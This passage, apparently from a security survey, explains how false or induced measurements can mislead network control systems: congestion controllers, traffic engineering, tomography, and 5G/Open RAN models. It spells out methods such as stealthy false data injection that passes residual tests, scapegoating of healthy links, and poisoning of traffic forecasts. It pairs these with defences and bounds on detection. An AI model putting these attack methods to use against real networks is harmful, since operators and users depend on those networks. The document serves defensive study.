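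The attacker can also make the quality worse instead of faking the reports. Meier and colleagues suggest that someone in the middle of a link could slow the traffic between viewers and one server site. The viewers would truthfully report poor quality, and whole groups of them would switch to another site and perhaps overload it. The damage could outlast the attack. Google once found that people who were given much slower search results made fewer searches even after the speed returned to normal.

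### Keeping a sender from settling on a rate

PCC, a congestion-control scheme proposed in 2015, chooses its sending rate by experiment. It sends slightly faster than its current rate for one short interval and slightly slower for another, then scores each rate by throughput and packet loss. It moves towards the rate with the better score. An attacker on the path can estimate the length of these intervals from the round-trip time and drop just enough packets to make the scores nearly equal. PCC then repeats the experiment with a larger difference, up to 5 per cent above and below the current rate.

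A sender at 100 megabits per second would thus keep alternating between 95 and 105. If the attacker did this to 1,000 such flows and they changed rate together, the total traffic arriving at their common destination would swing between 95 and 105 gigabits per second. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since Meier and colleagues report experiments for Blink but not for PCC or Pytheas.

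### Do trained models do worse?

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested whether congestion controllers with a trained component are easier to mislead than those with fixed rules. They trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for reducing utilisation, the share of the link's capacity that the controller uses. To stop the adversary from trading less traffic for shorter queues, they penalised it when queuing delay fell below its normal level.

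In one test, the adversary changed the controller's estimate of the minimum round-trip time by up to 50 per cent. In the other, it left the measurements unchanged and varied the link's real bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The table shows how many percentage points of utilisation each controller lost. The bandwidth figures are for the hostile pattern that caused the largest loss compared with random variation.

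| Controller | Type | Loss with false delay readings | Loss with hostile bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Partly trained | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Orca | Partly trained | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| TCP Vegas | Fixed rules | 10.6 | 16.7 |
| BBR | Fixed rules | 14.7 | Not tested |
| TCP Illinois | Fixed rules | Not tested | 18.4 |
| Cubic | Fixed rules | Not tested | 18.8 |
| TCP LP | Fixed rules | Not tested | 29.6 |

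Both trained controllers did better than all the others. They changed their sending much more abruptly, though Chen and colleagues had expected smoother changes. They also followed the available bandwidth more closely than Cubic, whose fixed rules kept it from catching up.

The result depends on what counts as harm. Canopy had the longest queuing delay on all six hostile bandwidth patterns, reaching 79 milliseconds in the worst case, compared with 17 for TCP Vegas, so someone on a video call might prefer the controller with the lower utilisation. The bandwidth patterns were also extreme. Their smoothness limit still allowed an average change of 48 megabits per second between steps, about half the full range. Falsifying the delay readings requires access to the sender's measuring software, and Chen and colleagues present that test as a diagnosis of sensitivity rather than a model of a real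 attacker.

A pattern designed to hurt one controller often hurt others more. Cubic's utilisation fell to 86.8 per cent under the pattern trained against it, but to 75.7 per cent under the pattern trained against TCP Vegas. An attacker may therefore not need to know which controller a victim uses.

Chen and colleagues then retrained Orca, using a hostile pattern a fifth of the time. Utilisation on the pattern trained against the original Orca rose from 85.49 to 91.66 per cent. On ordinary simulated traffic, utilisation rose by a point, but queuing delay increased from 14 to 21 milliseconds. Training a new adversary against the retrained Orca would be a harder test, since the old pattern exploited the old version's weaknesses.

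### Learned traffic engineering on unusual demand

Traffic engineering means choosing how to divide a large network's traffic among the available paths. Operators usually forecast the demand between each pair of sites, then compute the best division. *DOTE*, by Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, instead uses a neural network trained to compute the division directly from past demand.

Such a model can perform poorly when traffic demand is unlike any in its training data. *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues) presents a tool that searches for bad inputs without needing a precise model of every component. The tool found cases where a leading learned traffic-engineering system performed six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than the system's designers had found.

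*DOTE* also had trouble with real demand that had drifted from its training data. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compares it with a rival system, Symphony, which ignores past demand. When the goal was to minimise the load on the busiest link, the two did about equally well on randomly chosen later demand tables, but DOTE did worse on the 100 later tables furthest from the training data. The comparison comes from Symphony's designers, and each DOTE model's training was based on only 300 consecutive tables.

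Neither study involves an attacker on a live network, and the six-fold gap is a worst case that an attacker would still have to cause. Creating the required demand with real traffic could be difficult, because an attacker might have to send large volumes between many pairs of sites at once. Anyone who controls a collector would find it much easier to falsify the demand figures on their way to the model. The model would then decide how to split traffic using the false figures, and the network would route real traffic according to that split.

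### Checking whether the reports look right

For Blink, Meier and colleagues propose checking the timing of resent packets. After a real failure, each sender waits for a timeout that depends on its own round-trip time, so the first resends should arrive in a pattern that matches the round-trip times of the honest flows. An attacker would have to know those times to imitate the pattern, and Meier and colleagues consider them hard to learn from a host or a single link. In their attack on RouteScout, however, Pathak and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn a prefix's average round-trip time by watching its traffic or from public data. To pass the Blink check, the attacker would still need the full distribution, which is much more information than an average.

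The proposed defence for Pytheas is to examine how throughput varies within a group. If a few viewers report very low throughput while the rest report high throughput, either the group mixes viewers who do not belong together or some of them are lying. In both cases, Pytheas can handle the few separately so that they no longer affect the rest. This works only while the false reports are a minority and stand out. The proposed defences for PCC are to watch for losses that always fall in the faster interval or always in the slower one, and to reduce the maximum difference between the two rates.

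Pathak and colleagues built and tested a defence of this type. Their detector records selected features of the flows that Blink or RouteScout is using and compares the distribution of those features with the distribution it learned from harmless traffic. The harmless examples include congestion, packet loss and real failures, because otherwise a real outage would look like an attack. If the difference is large, the detector raises an alert, ideally before the system reroutes traffic. The researchers report that it detected the attacks on both systems.

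The detector makes the attacker's task harder, but an attacker who knew the features could try to imitate them as well. Like the backbone anomaly detector, it also needs someone to make sure that the traffic it learns from is harmless.

### Authentication inside the switch

In 2019, Meier and colleagues objected that authentication would require changes to widely used protocols and that programmable switches lacked the necessary cryptographic operations. Ranjitha, Panna and colleagues (2025) weakened the second objection in *Securing In-Network Traffic Control Systems with P4Auth* by building message authentication from simple operations that the hardware supports. Their prototype runs on Intel's Tofino, a commercial switch chip.

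P4Auth protects messages between the controller and the switch chip, and between the chips of different switches. Ordinary encryption protects the connection from the controller to the switch's operating system, but a compromised operating system can still change values on their way to or from the chip. Such a compromise is realistic. Ranjitha and colleagues found 382 known vulnerabilities across 15 components in a 2023 version of SONiC, an open-source switch operating system. Of these, 139 were rated high or critical, and software updates could fix 79 of those.

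The P4Auth paper demonstrates the protection on RouteScout and on HULA, where switches exchange packets reporting how busy each path is. In one example, an attacker changes a path's reported load from 50 to 10 per cent, so that the receiving switch prefers it to two others with loads of 20 and 30 per cent. With P4Auth, the altered message fails the check.

P4Auth's key exchange needs more scrutiny. The switches agree on secret keys using a modified version of Diffie-Hellman, a method for two parties to derive a shared secret over an open channel. The usual version relies on exponentiation because it is very hard to reverse. P4Auth replaces exponentiation with simple bit operations, and Ranjitha and colleagues state that the keys remain confidential.

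The P4Auth paper explicitly leaves out attacks that use hostile traffic. If someone sends RouteScout fake connection packets, the chip computes a misleading average and P4Auth delivers it intact.

### Independent inputs, active checks and a supervisor

Blink already samples 64 flows, but they are not independent if one botnet can supply half of them. A larger sample would not help, because the attacker's expected share would stay the same. Blink would need a different kind of evidence, but Meier and colleagues object that a second signal may not exist or may not be independent. CrossCheck, a later system, compares many signals that already exist in the network.

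A switch could also send a probe along the suspect path and wait for a reply. An attacker who controls only remote hosts could fake retransmissions but could not easily stop the probe, though an attacker on the path could drop it. Meier and colleagues object that probing takes time. A delay of a fifth of a second would be minor compared with an outage of several minutes, but it would be too long for a system that balances load packet by packet.

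Meier and colleagues' broadest proposal is to separate the fast system, which they call the driver, from a slower supervisor that limits the driver's actions. The driver runs in the switch and regularly sends its state to the supervisor, which runs elsewhere. The supervisor compares this state with a model of plausible network behaviour, estimates the risk that someone is feeding the driver false inputs, and returns the range of changes the driver may make next. Waiting for the supervisor before every decision would slow the driver down, so it would make some decisions alone within the latest limits. They do not specify which decisions, and they did not build the supervisor.

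For Blink, a supervisor could forbid rerouting through networks that the operator does not trust, which would stop an attacker from pulling traffic through them. It could also cap the number of prefixes that Blink may move in a minute. The cap would limit the scale of an attack, but it would also delay recovery from a real cable cut that affects many prefixes at once. If the operator sets the cap high enough for a real cut, an attacker who can imitate one can move just as much traffic.

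## Falsified path measurements that blame the wrong link

An operator who knows that a path is slow must then find the link responsible. Routers could report this directly, but some lack this function and others belong to a different company. Network tomography instead calculates the delay or loss of each link from measurements over whole paths. Monitors, which are computers at chosen points in the network, send probe packets to each other, and software solves equations to estimate the delay or loss of each link. An attacker who falsifies the right combination of measurements can make the software identify a healthy link as the cause, and the equations show how many false measurements that takes.

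### Working out link delays from path delays

Suppose link 1 joins computers A and B with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and link 2 joins B and C with a delay of 20 milliseconds. The operator measures three paths.

| Path | Crosses link 1 | Crosses link 2 | Measured delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| A to C | 1 | 1 | 30 |

In tomography, the equation for this is *y* = *Hx*, where *x* is the list of unknown link delays, *y* is the list of path measurements, and *H* is the grid of ones and zeros in the middle of the table. Packet loss fits the same form when delivery rates are expressed as logarithms. If two links deliver 90 and 80 per cent of packets, a path through both delivers 72 per cent, and the logarithm of 0.72 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8.

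Any two of the three readings would be enough to find both delays, so the third is redundant. Real readings contain small errors and never agree perfectly, so the software chooses the estimate *x̂* that makes the sum of squared differences between *y* and *Hx̂* as small as possible. The solution is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*y*.

In the example, this gives *x̂*₁ = (2*y*₁ − *y*₂ + *y*₃)/3 = 10 for link 1 and *x̂*₂ = (−*y*₁ + 2*y*₂ + *y*₃)/3 = 20 for link 2.

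### The residual test

Like the backbone anomaly detector, this test raises an alarm when the length of the residual exceeds a threshold. Here the residual is *r* = *y* − *Hx̂*, the measured path delays minus those implied by the estimate, and it is zero for the honest readings. If the A-to-B reading is falsely 25, the operator receives 25, 20 and 30, and the best estimate becomes 20 for link 1 and 15 for link 2. Those delays would produce readings of 20, 15 and 35, so the residual is (5, 5, −5), with a length of about 8.7.

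Electricity companies use the same test when they estimate the state of a power grid from its meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) explains that an operator can derive the threshold from an acceptable false positive rate if the measurement errors follow a bell curve. The squared length, divided by the variance of the errors, then follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of measurements and *n* the number of unknowns. With errors of about 1 millisecond and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the threshold in the example is 1.96. The false reading of 25 far exceeds it, but a reading wrong by 3.4 milliseconds would pass the test about half the time.

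The alarm does not tell the operator which reading to discard, because each of the three could be the false one.

| If the false reading is | Link 1 must be (ms) | Link 2 must be (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 20 |
| B to C | 25 | 5 |
| A to C | 25 | 20 |

A common remedy in power grids is to remove the measurement with the largest residual and repeat the test. This does not help here because all three residuals are the same size. Ruling out impossible values sometimes helps. If the false reading had been 35, the B-to-C explanation would have required a delay of −5 on link 2, so the operator could have rejected it.

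### False readings that fit the equations

An attacker who also changes the A-to-C reading can avoid the alarm. The readings 25, 20 and 45 fit link delays of 25 and 20, so the residual is zero and the operator sends an engineer to look at link 1.

The general method is to choose the error *c* that the estimate should contain, then add *a* = *Hc* to the measurements. In the example, *c* = (15, 0) and *a* = (15, 0, 15). The new estimate is

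(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*y* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

because (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*H* cancels out. The new residual is

*y* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂*,

which is the old one. Liu and colleagues proved this for power grids, including the usual case in which the estimate gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The result does not depend on the readings being free of noise. If the honest readings would have passed the test, the falsified ones pass too, however large *c* is.

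The attacker can leave the A-to-C reading unchanged. With *c* = (15, −15), the readings become 25, 5 and 30, which moves 15 milliseconds of delay from one link to the other without changing the total.

A better estimator would not solve the problem, because a network whose links really had delays of 25 and 20 milliseconds would also produce the readings 25, 20 and 45. A neural network would receive the same input in both cases. The operator needs other information, such as a record that link 1 has taken 10 milliseconds all month. An attacker who raises the readings gradually can also corrupt that record, as in the poisoning of the backbone anomaly detector.

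This attack requires knowledge of *H* and control over several measurements, which Liu and colleagues call strong requirements. But the number of measurements can be small. They simulated standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (the junctions of a power grid). On the largest, an attacker could in most cases put a specific error into one chosen variable by compromising only 10 of the 1,122 meters. The other 1,112 offered no protection because their readings did not depend on that variable. The study used a linear approximation of the power equations, which is less accurate than the full model. The linear form is much more accurate for link delays, because delays along a path add up.

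### How many false measurements an operator can detect or correct

In general, an attack is invisible only if it has the form *Hc* for some nonzero *c*. Let *s* be the smallest number of measurements that any such *Hc* changes. An attacker who falsifies fewer than *s* measurements always leaves a contradiction, at least if no noise hides it. In the example, raising the delay on link 1, raising it on link 2, and moving delay between the links each change two readings. So *s* is 2, and the operator can detect any one false reading but not every pair.

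Equivalently, an operator can detect any *q* false measurements exactly when the rest still determine *x* after any *q* are removed, which means that *s* > *q*. This is because if some *Hc* changes only *q* measurements, the operator cannot distinguish *x* from *x* + *c* without those *q*.

Correcting false measurements takes twice as much redundancy. Suppose two different answers each fit all but at most *q* of the readings. They agree on every reading that both fit, so they can disagree on at most 2*q* readings. If *s* > 2*q*, this is impossible and only one answer remains. If *s* is 2*q* or less, an attacker can choose two answers that disagree on at most 2*q* readings and falsify half of those. Each answer then requires no more than *q* readings to be false, and the operator cannot choose between them. Correction is therefore possible only if the remaining measurements still determine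 *x* after any 2*q* are removed. In the example, removing two readings leaves one equation for two unknowns, so the operator cannot correct even one false reading.

*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that a system that survives the loss of any 2*q* measurements can detect 2*q* false ones and correct *q*, and that the smallest undetectable attack needs 2*q* + 1 false measurements. The rule for the median is a special case. When five collectors measure the same delay, *H* is a single column of five ones and *s* is 5, so the operator can detect four false reports and correct two.

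Correcting one false reading in the two-link example takes five measurements. Four are never enough because only three paths are possible, so at least two measurements must cover the same path, and removing the other two leaves only one equation for two links. Five are enough if the operator measures each link twice and the whole path once. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern as an illustration. The next table shows what happens when the operator picks the answer that assumes the fewest false readings.

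| A to B, A to B, B to C, B to C, A to C (ms) | False readings | Answer with the fewest false readings | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 10, 20, 20, 30 | 1 | 10 and 20 (correct) | Yes |
| 25, 25, 20, 20, 30 | 2 | 25 and 20 (wrong) | Yes |
| 25, 25, 20, 20, 45 | 3 | 25 and 20 (wrong) | No |

In the middle row, the operator should stop acting on the estimate when the alarm is raised. Trying to repair the estimate would mean discarding the only correct measurement that contradicts the false ones.

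A blocked source does less harm than a false one. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) treats a denial-of-service attack on a sensor as the removal of that sensor. The operator knows which sensor is missing, so the loss uses up one unit of redundancy, while a false sensor uses up two. With *q* false and *b* blocked sources, correction requires a total of *s* > 2*q* + *b* sources, so seven collectors of the same delay can cope with two false reports and two blocked ones.

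### Finding the count and the answer

For a large network, *s* is hard to calculate. A simple method is to remove every possible set of sources in turn and check whether the rest still determine the state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) note that this can mean checking 2^*p* cases for *p* sources. That is about 8 million cases for 23 sources and about 10³⁰ for 100. Fawzi and colleagues think a much faster general method is very unlikely to exist. An operator may therefore have many spare measurements without knowing how many false ones the network can withstand.

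Finding the answer that requires the fewest false readings is also hard in general. A practical substitute is to minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the readings and the estimate, which standard software can do quickly. For the first row of the table above, this gives the correct delays of 10 and 20. Least squares, which like the mean is sensitive to a single large error, gives 15.6 and 18.1.

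The fast substitute requires a stricter condition than *s* > 2*q*. For any two different answers, the total change in the readings from any *q* sources must be smaller than the total change in the readings from all the others. The five readings meet this condition for one false source. If a few measurements in a network respond much more strongly than the rest, an attacker who controls them could defeat the fast method even though the slow one would still find the right answer.

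### Recovering some links when others are lost

An operator who cannot correct every link may still be able to trust some of them. Halder and colleagues worked out exactly which link delays, and which sums of link delays, remain reliable. Each is safe against *q* false measurements if the operator can still calculate it after deleting any 2*q* measurements.

They applied this to a small tomography example. With one false path measurement, the operator could recover the individual delays of links 3 and 5, but only the sum of the delays of links 4, 6 and 7. With two false measurements, the operator could not reliably recover any link delay or sum of delays. A controller could use a list of the recoverable values to decide which estimates to act on automatically and which to leave to an engineer. The list depends only on the paths, so the operator can prepare it before any attack. Calculating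 it is hard in general for large networks, for the same reason that calculating *s* is.

Path measurements also use redundancy less efficiently than measurements that combine the unknowns with random coefficients, because each probe either crosses a link or does not, and many paths share the same links. For random measurements, Halder and colleagues show that all the unknowns can be recovered if *q* is at most (*m* − *n*)/2, and that no unknown can be reliably recovered beyond that limit. Four random measurements of two unknowns would therefore correct one false value, while the paths in the example needed five.

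### Systems that change over time

So far we have assumed that link delays are constant. When they change in a known way, a false source's readings must also be consistent over time, and any inconsistency can reveal it. This problem is called secure state estimation, and most research on it concerns power grids, factories and other physical plants. Fawzi and colleagues consider a system whose state follows *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), with sensor readings *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*). Here *A* describes how the state changes, *C* corresponds to *H*, and *e*(*t*) contains the attacker's changes to the readings. They assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, since taking over a new one usually takes much longer than collecting a few readings.

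Let supp(*v*) be the set of sensors for which the list *v* is not zero. The operator can correct *q* false sensors after *T* rounds of readings exactly when, for every *z* other than zero,

|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*^(*T*−1)*z*)| > 2*q*.

Here *z* is a possible mistake about the starting state, and more than 2*q* sensors must detect it in at least one round. With *T* = 1, this is the earlier rule *s* > 2*q*.

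To see the benefit, suppose that every minute link 1 takes on link 2's previous delay, and link 2 takes on the average of the two previous delays. Real networks are not this regular. Delays of 10 and 20 become 20 and 15, so the honest readings are 10, 20 and 30 in the first minute and 20, 15 and 35 in the second. The attacker again reports 25 for A to B in the first minute, and may report anything in the second.

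If the B-to-C reading were the false one, the delays would have started at 25 and 5 and changed to 5 and 15. The A-to-C reading would then be 20, but it is 35. If the A-to-C reading were the false one, the delays would have started at 25 and 20, and link 2 would now be at 22.5, but the B-to-C reading is 15. So only the A-to-B source can be false. Three sources are now enough to correct one false source, which was impossible with a single round of readings.

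Rounds beyond the number of state variables add nothing, and the number of compromised sensors that can be corrected is always below half the total. Almost every choice of *A* and *C* reaches the largest whole number below half. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) also requires more than twice as many sensors as compromised ones. Engineers can often derive *A* for a physical plant from the laws of physics, but link delays depend on what thousands of users do next, so the extra rounds would probably help much less in a communications network.

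### Making a healthy link the scapegoat

An attacker can mislead tomography without forging any readings. Suppose the operator of the two-link network measures only A to B and A to C, and an attacker has taken over computer A. Computer A forwards probes to B normally but delays probes to C by 15 milliseconds. The readings are 10 and 45 milliseconds, so tomography estimates a normal 10 for link 1 and 35 for link 2. The A to C reading is an induced measurement, so authentication does not help. If the operator also measured B to C, that reading would still be 20, and the residual test would catch the attack.

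Zhao, Lu and Wang (2017) called this scapegoating in *When Seeing Isn't Believing*. Their attackers can only delay or drop packets, and only on paths that pass through them. In a chosen-victim attack, the attackers blame a particular link. In a maximum-damage attack, they pick whichever victims allow the most disruption. In obfuscation, they make many links look moderately bad so none stands out.

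Whether the attack can remain hidden depends on a condition that Zhao and colleagues call a perfect cut, in which every measured path across the victim link also passes through an attacker. With a perfect cut, the attackers can add the same delay to all of those paths and no others. This satisfies *a* = *Hc*, with *c* zero except at the victim link.

Their conference slides show that a large number of measurements may help little. The example network has ten links and 23 measured paths between three monitors, giving 13 more measurements than unknowns. Link 1 joins monitor M1 to router A, whose only other neighbours are routers B and C, both compromised. Eleven of the paths cross link 1, and all of them go through B or C. If the two routers delay those paths equally and leave the other twelve alone, all 23 measurements consistently indicate that link 1 is at fault. The *q* and 2*q* rules are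 based on the number of false measurements, and here two compromised routers can produce eleven.

### What the experiments found

A longer version of the study, *Measurement Integrity Attacks against Network Tomography*, simulated the attacks on the topology of a real internet provider, with 108 nodes and 152 links, and on a random wireless network of 100 nodes with an average of five neighbours each. Honest links had delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. In the tomography, a link counted as normal if its delay was below 100 milliseconds and abnormal if it was above 800. Attackers could add at most 2,000 milliseconds to a path.

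The attackers in the 2017 version knew every measured path, while those in the longer version knew only the paths that passed through them. On the provider's network, chosen-victim attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time when attackers were on 70 per cent of the measured paths, and 67 per cent of the time when they were on 80 per cent. With attackers on every path, all three strategies always succeeded. Maximum-damage attacks were easier than chosen-victim attacks because they did not require a particular victim. Obfuscation was the hardest, succeeding 60 per cent of the time on the provider's network and 48 per cent on the wireless one when attackers were on 90 per cent of the paths.

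Attackers on 70 or 80 per cent of the measured paths would already have enormous control over a network. However, the simulations chose the compromised nodes at random, while a real intruder could look for a router that many paths share. In the 2017 results, a single attacker was also likely to succeed when free to choose the victim.

These figures count an attack as successful if tomography blamed the wrong link, whether or not the residual test would have detected it. Zhao and colleagues ran that test separately, with an alarm when the absolute differences between measured and calculated path delays added up to more than 200 milliseconds. It detected every attack without a perfect cut, missed every attack with one, and raised no false alarms. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two detection rates, but its theorem and chart both support the version given here.) An operator who runs the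 test therefore has to worry mainly about perfect cuts. The lack of false alarms is less impressive, because the simulated links were never congested enough to come near the threshold.

Their theorem also shows that the test fails when the number of measured paths equals the number of links. There is then no redundancy, so any readings will fit some set of link delays. Earlier tomography researchers often tried to use as few monitors as possible, which saves money but can leave the operator without redundancy.

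The definition of a normal link may also have made the attacks look easier, because it includes any delay estimate below 100 milliseconds, even a negative one. Rejecting clearly negative estimates would have no downside and might have stopped some of the attacks that lacked a perfect cut.

### Finding the attacker and adding better paths

Detecting an attack does not identify the attacker. Zhao and colleagues locate a malicious link by showing that it handles packets differently depending on their destination. In their example, link 1 joins monitor M1 to a hub, and three more links join the hub to monitors M3, M4 and M5. M1 is malicious and delays its packets to M4 and M5 by 1,000 milliseconds, but not those to M3. All other delays are close to zero.

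The M3 path has no delay, so link 1 should have none. The M4 and M5 paths each take 1,000 milliseconds. If the hub is also a monitor, the operator can measure the delay on the last link to M5 and add it to the M4 path's delay, which gives 1,000 for link 1 and the two outer links together. The M4 and M5 path delays added together count link 1 twice, so subtracting that total gives link 1's delay as 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 milliseconds. Link 1 cannot have delays of both 0 and 1,000, so something at one of its ends is treating some packets differently from others.

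Probing link 1 directly would not have worked, since the attacker has no reason to delay a packet that never crosses a victim link. The comparison needs at least three paths that share only the suspect link, and monitors at the points where they separate. Some malicious links were impossible to locate even when every node was a monitor. The success rate fell sharply once attackers were on 90 per cent of the paths that crossed victim links, because hardly any paths without attackers were left to compare.

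*Stealthy DGoS Attack* (Chiu and He, 2021) studies a related attack that degrades service as much as possible without letting tomography locate the cause. As defences, Zhao and colleagues suggest hiding the measurement paths from attackers and placing monitors so that no single node is on too many paths. Hiding the paths may delay an attacker, but they warn against relying on it.

In *A fault diagnosis method to defend scapegoating attack in network tomography*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a procedure for choosing better paths. Their method looks for the sets of links that would give an attacker a cut the current measurements do not cover. It then selects a small group of links that covers all those sets and generates extra monitoring paths across them. Finding the smallest such group would take too long on a large network, so the method picks the most useful link at each step and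 accepts a slightly larger group. The researchers report that it worked on real network datasets.

Adding a monitor is a better use of money than repeating existing measurements. In the network with 23 paths, the operator could measure all eleven paths across link 1 a hundred times each, and B and C would delay every probe. A single monitor at router A could measure link 1 from M1 without going through B or C, and would find a normal delay. B and C could then keep the measurements consistent only by making the links between themselves and A look slow, which would draw attention to their own routers. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) similarly found that, in simulated mobile networks, three measurements that the attacker could not influence raised the tolerable number of false ones from two to six.

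## False load and signal reports in mobile networks

The monitors in network tomography usually belong to the operator. A mobile network also depends on measurements from its customers' phones, which anyone can buy and modify. In the newer Open RAN design, the base stations and the software that controls them can come from several companies, so the operator has to trust more parties.

### Who measures what

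Some measurements can only come from the handset (here, any device that connects to the network). A handset measures the signal strength of each nearby cell (the area one base station antenna covers). It also reports a channel quality indicator, which the base station uses to judge how fast it can send, and the amount of data waiting in the handset's buffer. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these sources and the software that uses them.

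The base station counts what it handles itself, such as throughput, connected handsets, handovers between cells, retransmissions and the physical resource blocks in use, the small units of frequency and time it allocates to handsets. A handset cannot rewrite these counters, but it can raise them by sending or downloading more data, which produces an induced measurement.

Mayhoub and colleagues cite an analysis in which signal strength, signal quality, channel quality and the chosen transmission scheme were closely related, which suggests that an operator could monitor fewer of them. Checking these values against each other gives little protection against a handset that sends false reports, because the handset supplies most of them and can keep them consistent.

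### How an Open RAN controller uses the measurements

A traditional base station is a sealed product from one vendor. Open RAN splits it into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, with published interfaces between them, and adds two controllers. The near-real-time controller makes decisions in 10 milliseconds to 1 second and runs applications called xApps. The non-real-time controller takes longer than a second and runs rApps, which set policies that limit what the xApps may do. Companies other than the equipment vendor can write both.

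The distributed and central units report to the near-real-time controller over an interface called E2, and the controller sends commands back over the same interface. An xApp can subscribe to figures for a handset, a cell or a slice (a share of the network set aside for one type of service). Depending on its job, it may then move handsets between cells, change their share of capacity, redirect antenna beams or switch cells off.

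*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes how four xApps steer traffic in the open-source version of the controller. The first writes the incoming reports to a database. The second looks for handsets with unusually poor service. The third forecasts the service quality each of those handsets would get from every neighbouring cell. The fourth compares the forecasts and, if the policy allows, moves the handset to a better cell.

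Mobile networks use load forecasts to save energy. Mayhoub and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an rApp predicted traffic from a Vodafone dataset and decided when to switch off spare capacity. It also sent a policy that forbade the traffic-steering xApp from moving handsets to cells about to shut down.

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule for sharing capacity. For example, an xApp might allocate one resource block for every 2 megabits per second that a handset needs. If a handset should be getting 20 megabits per second but the report shows 14, the xApp gives it three more blocks. A false report of 14 would have the same effect, making those blocks unavailable to other handsets.

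### An attacker with ordinary handsets

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who owns some handsets and can change their behaviour, but does not break into any system. The attacker roughly knows what kind of data the network's models use, but cannot see the models or their outputs, and so has to guess which changes will do damage. The paper tests six applications proposed for 5G.

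| Application | What the attacker did | Accuracy before | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting traffic into active use and background activity | Added junk bytes to packets from six devices | 99% | Small for three devices, large for the other three |
| Predicting channel quality from other measurements | Reported false signal strength or sent extra traffic | 95% | Large loss from false signal strength; none from extra packets or extra bytes alone |
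| Predicting channel quality from past reports | Sent one false report a minute | Not applicable | Errors built up over ten minutes |
| Recognising how a radio signal is modulated | Added noise to the signal | 82% and 72% for two models | Both models failed when the noise was strong |
| Dividing transmission power among handsets | Reported a false position | Not applicable | Other handsets in the cell lost 3–20% of their spectral efficiency |
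| Choosing a slice from network settings | Changed the day and hour of use | 100% | None |

For the first four applications, the study plots the losses without stating exact figures. It tested an attack during training only on the first application, where the six devices were about 5 per cent of the hosts. The researchers replaced a growing share of these devices' training records with altered ones, and performance across the whole network began to fall once half were altered. Accuracy before the attack was 99 per cent, but more than 95 per cent of the traffic was background, so a model that labelled all traffic as background would have scored almost as well.

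In the third application, an attacker may need only a few false reports. The model predicted the next channel quality value from the previous 30, with one report per second. Ten false reports in ten minutes are under 2 per cent of the total, but each stays in the model's input for 30 predictions, so together they affect about 300 of the 600. The model also retrained on every new report, so a false value could still corrupt predictions after it had left the input. Reporting a value of zero did much more damage than reporting one within three points of the truth.

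In the power-allocation case, the neural network computed a suitable division of power for the positions reported by 20 handsets, but one position was false. That handset reported being farther from its base station than it was, gained about 3 per cent in spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of radio spectrum), and left less power for the others. Making the model more robust would not help, because it should give more power to a handset that really is far away, so the operator would have to check the reported position.

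Retraining the second application's model on examples of the attack protected it with little downside, and removing the falsified inputs stopped the attack completely. But both defences require the operator to guess which inputs an attacker will falsify. The sixth application was safe because nearly all its inputs came from the network's own settings, which suggests that a designer should avoid handset reports where a network measurement would work.

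These were prototypes trained on public data, some of it not from mobile networks. The traffic in the first test came from a university campus in 2013. Apruzzese and colleagues note that no 5G equipment with machine learning was available for research at the time, although several telecommunications companies told them that the attacks were feasible.

### Poisoned traffic forecasts

Also in 2022, Zheng and Li's *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* studied attackers who control base stations. It used Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan and Trentino, took 100 cells from each area, and made 20 of them malicious. Each malicious cell knew only its own data and did not cooperate with the others.

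In the first experiment, all cells sent their traffic records to a central server, which trained one forecasting model. Malicious cells could change each value by up to 20 per cent of the range between their lowest and highest traffic. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts for Milan.

| Traffic | No attack | Poisoned | Poisoned, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.339 |
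| Calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.137 |

The filter added up the changes between neighbouring points in each training sample and discarded the 20 per cent of samples with the largest totals. Poisoned samples usually had large jumps between points, which are rare in real traffic. The filter worked well in Milan, but in Trentino it raised the error for calls to 1.54, compared with 1.14 when the poisoned samples were left in. It also requires an estimate of how many cells are malicious, and an attacker who knew about it could try smoother changes.

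In the second experiment, the cells used federated learning, so they sent model changes to the server instead of traffic records. This let a malicious cell multiply its changes by a thousand or more. When the server combined the changes by plain averaging, the error for internet traffic in Milan rose from 0.11 to 35 million.

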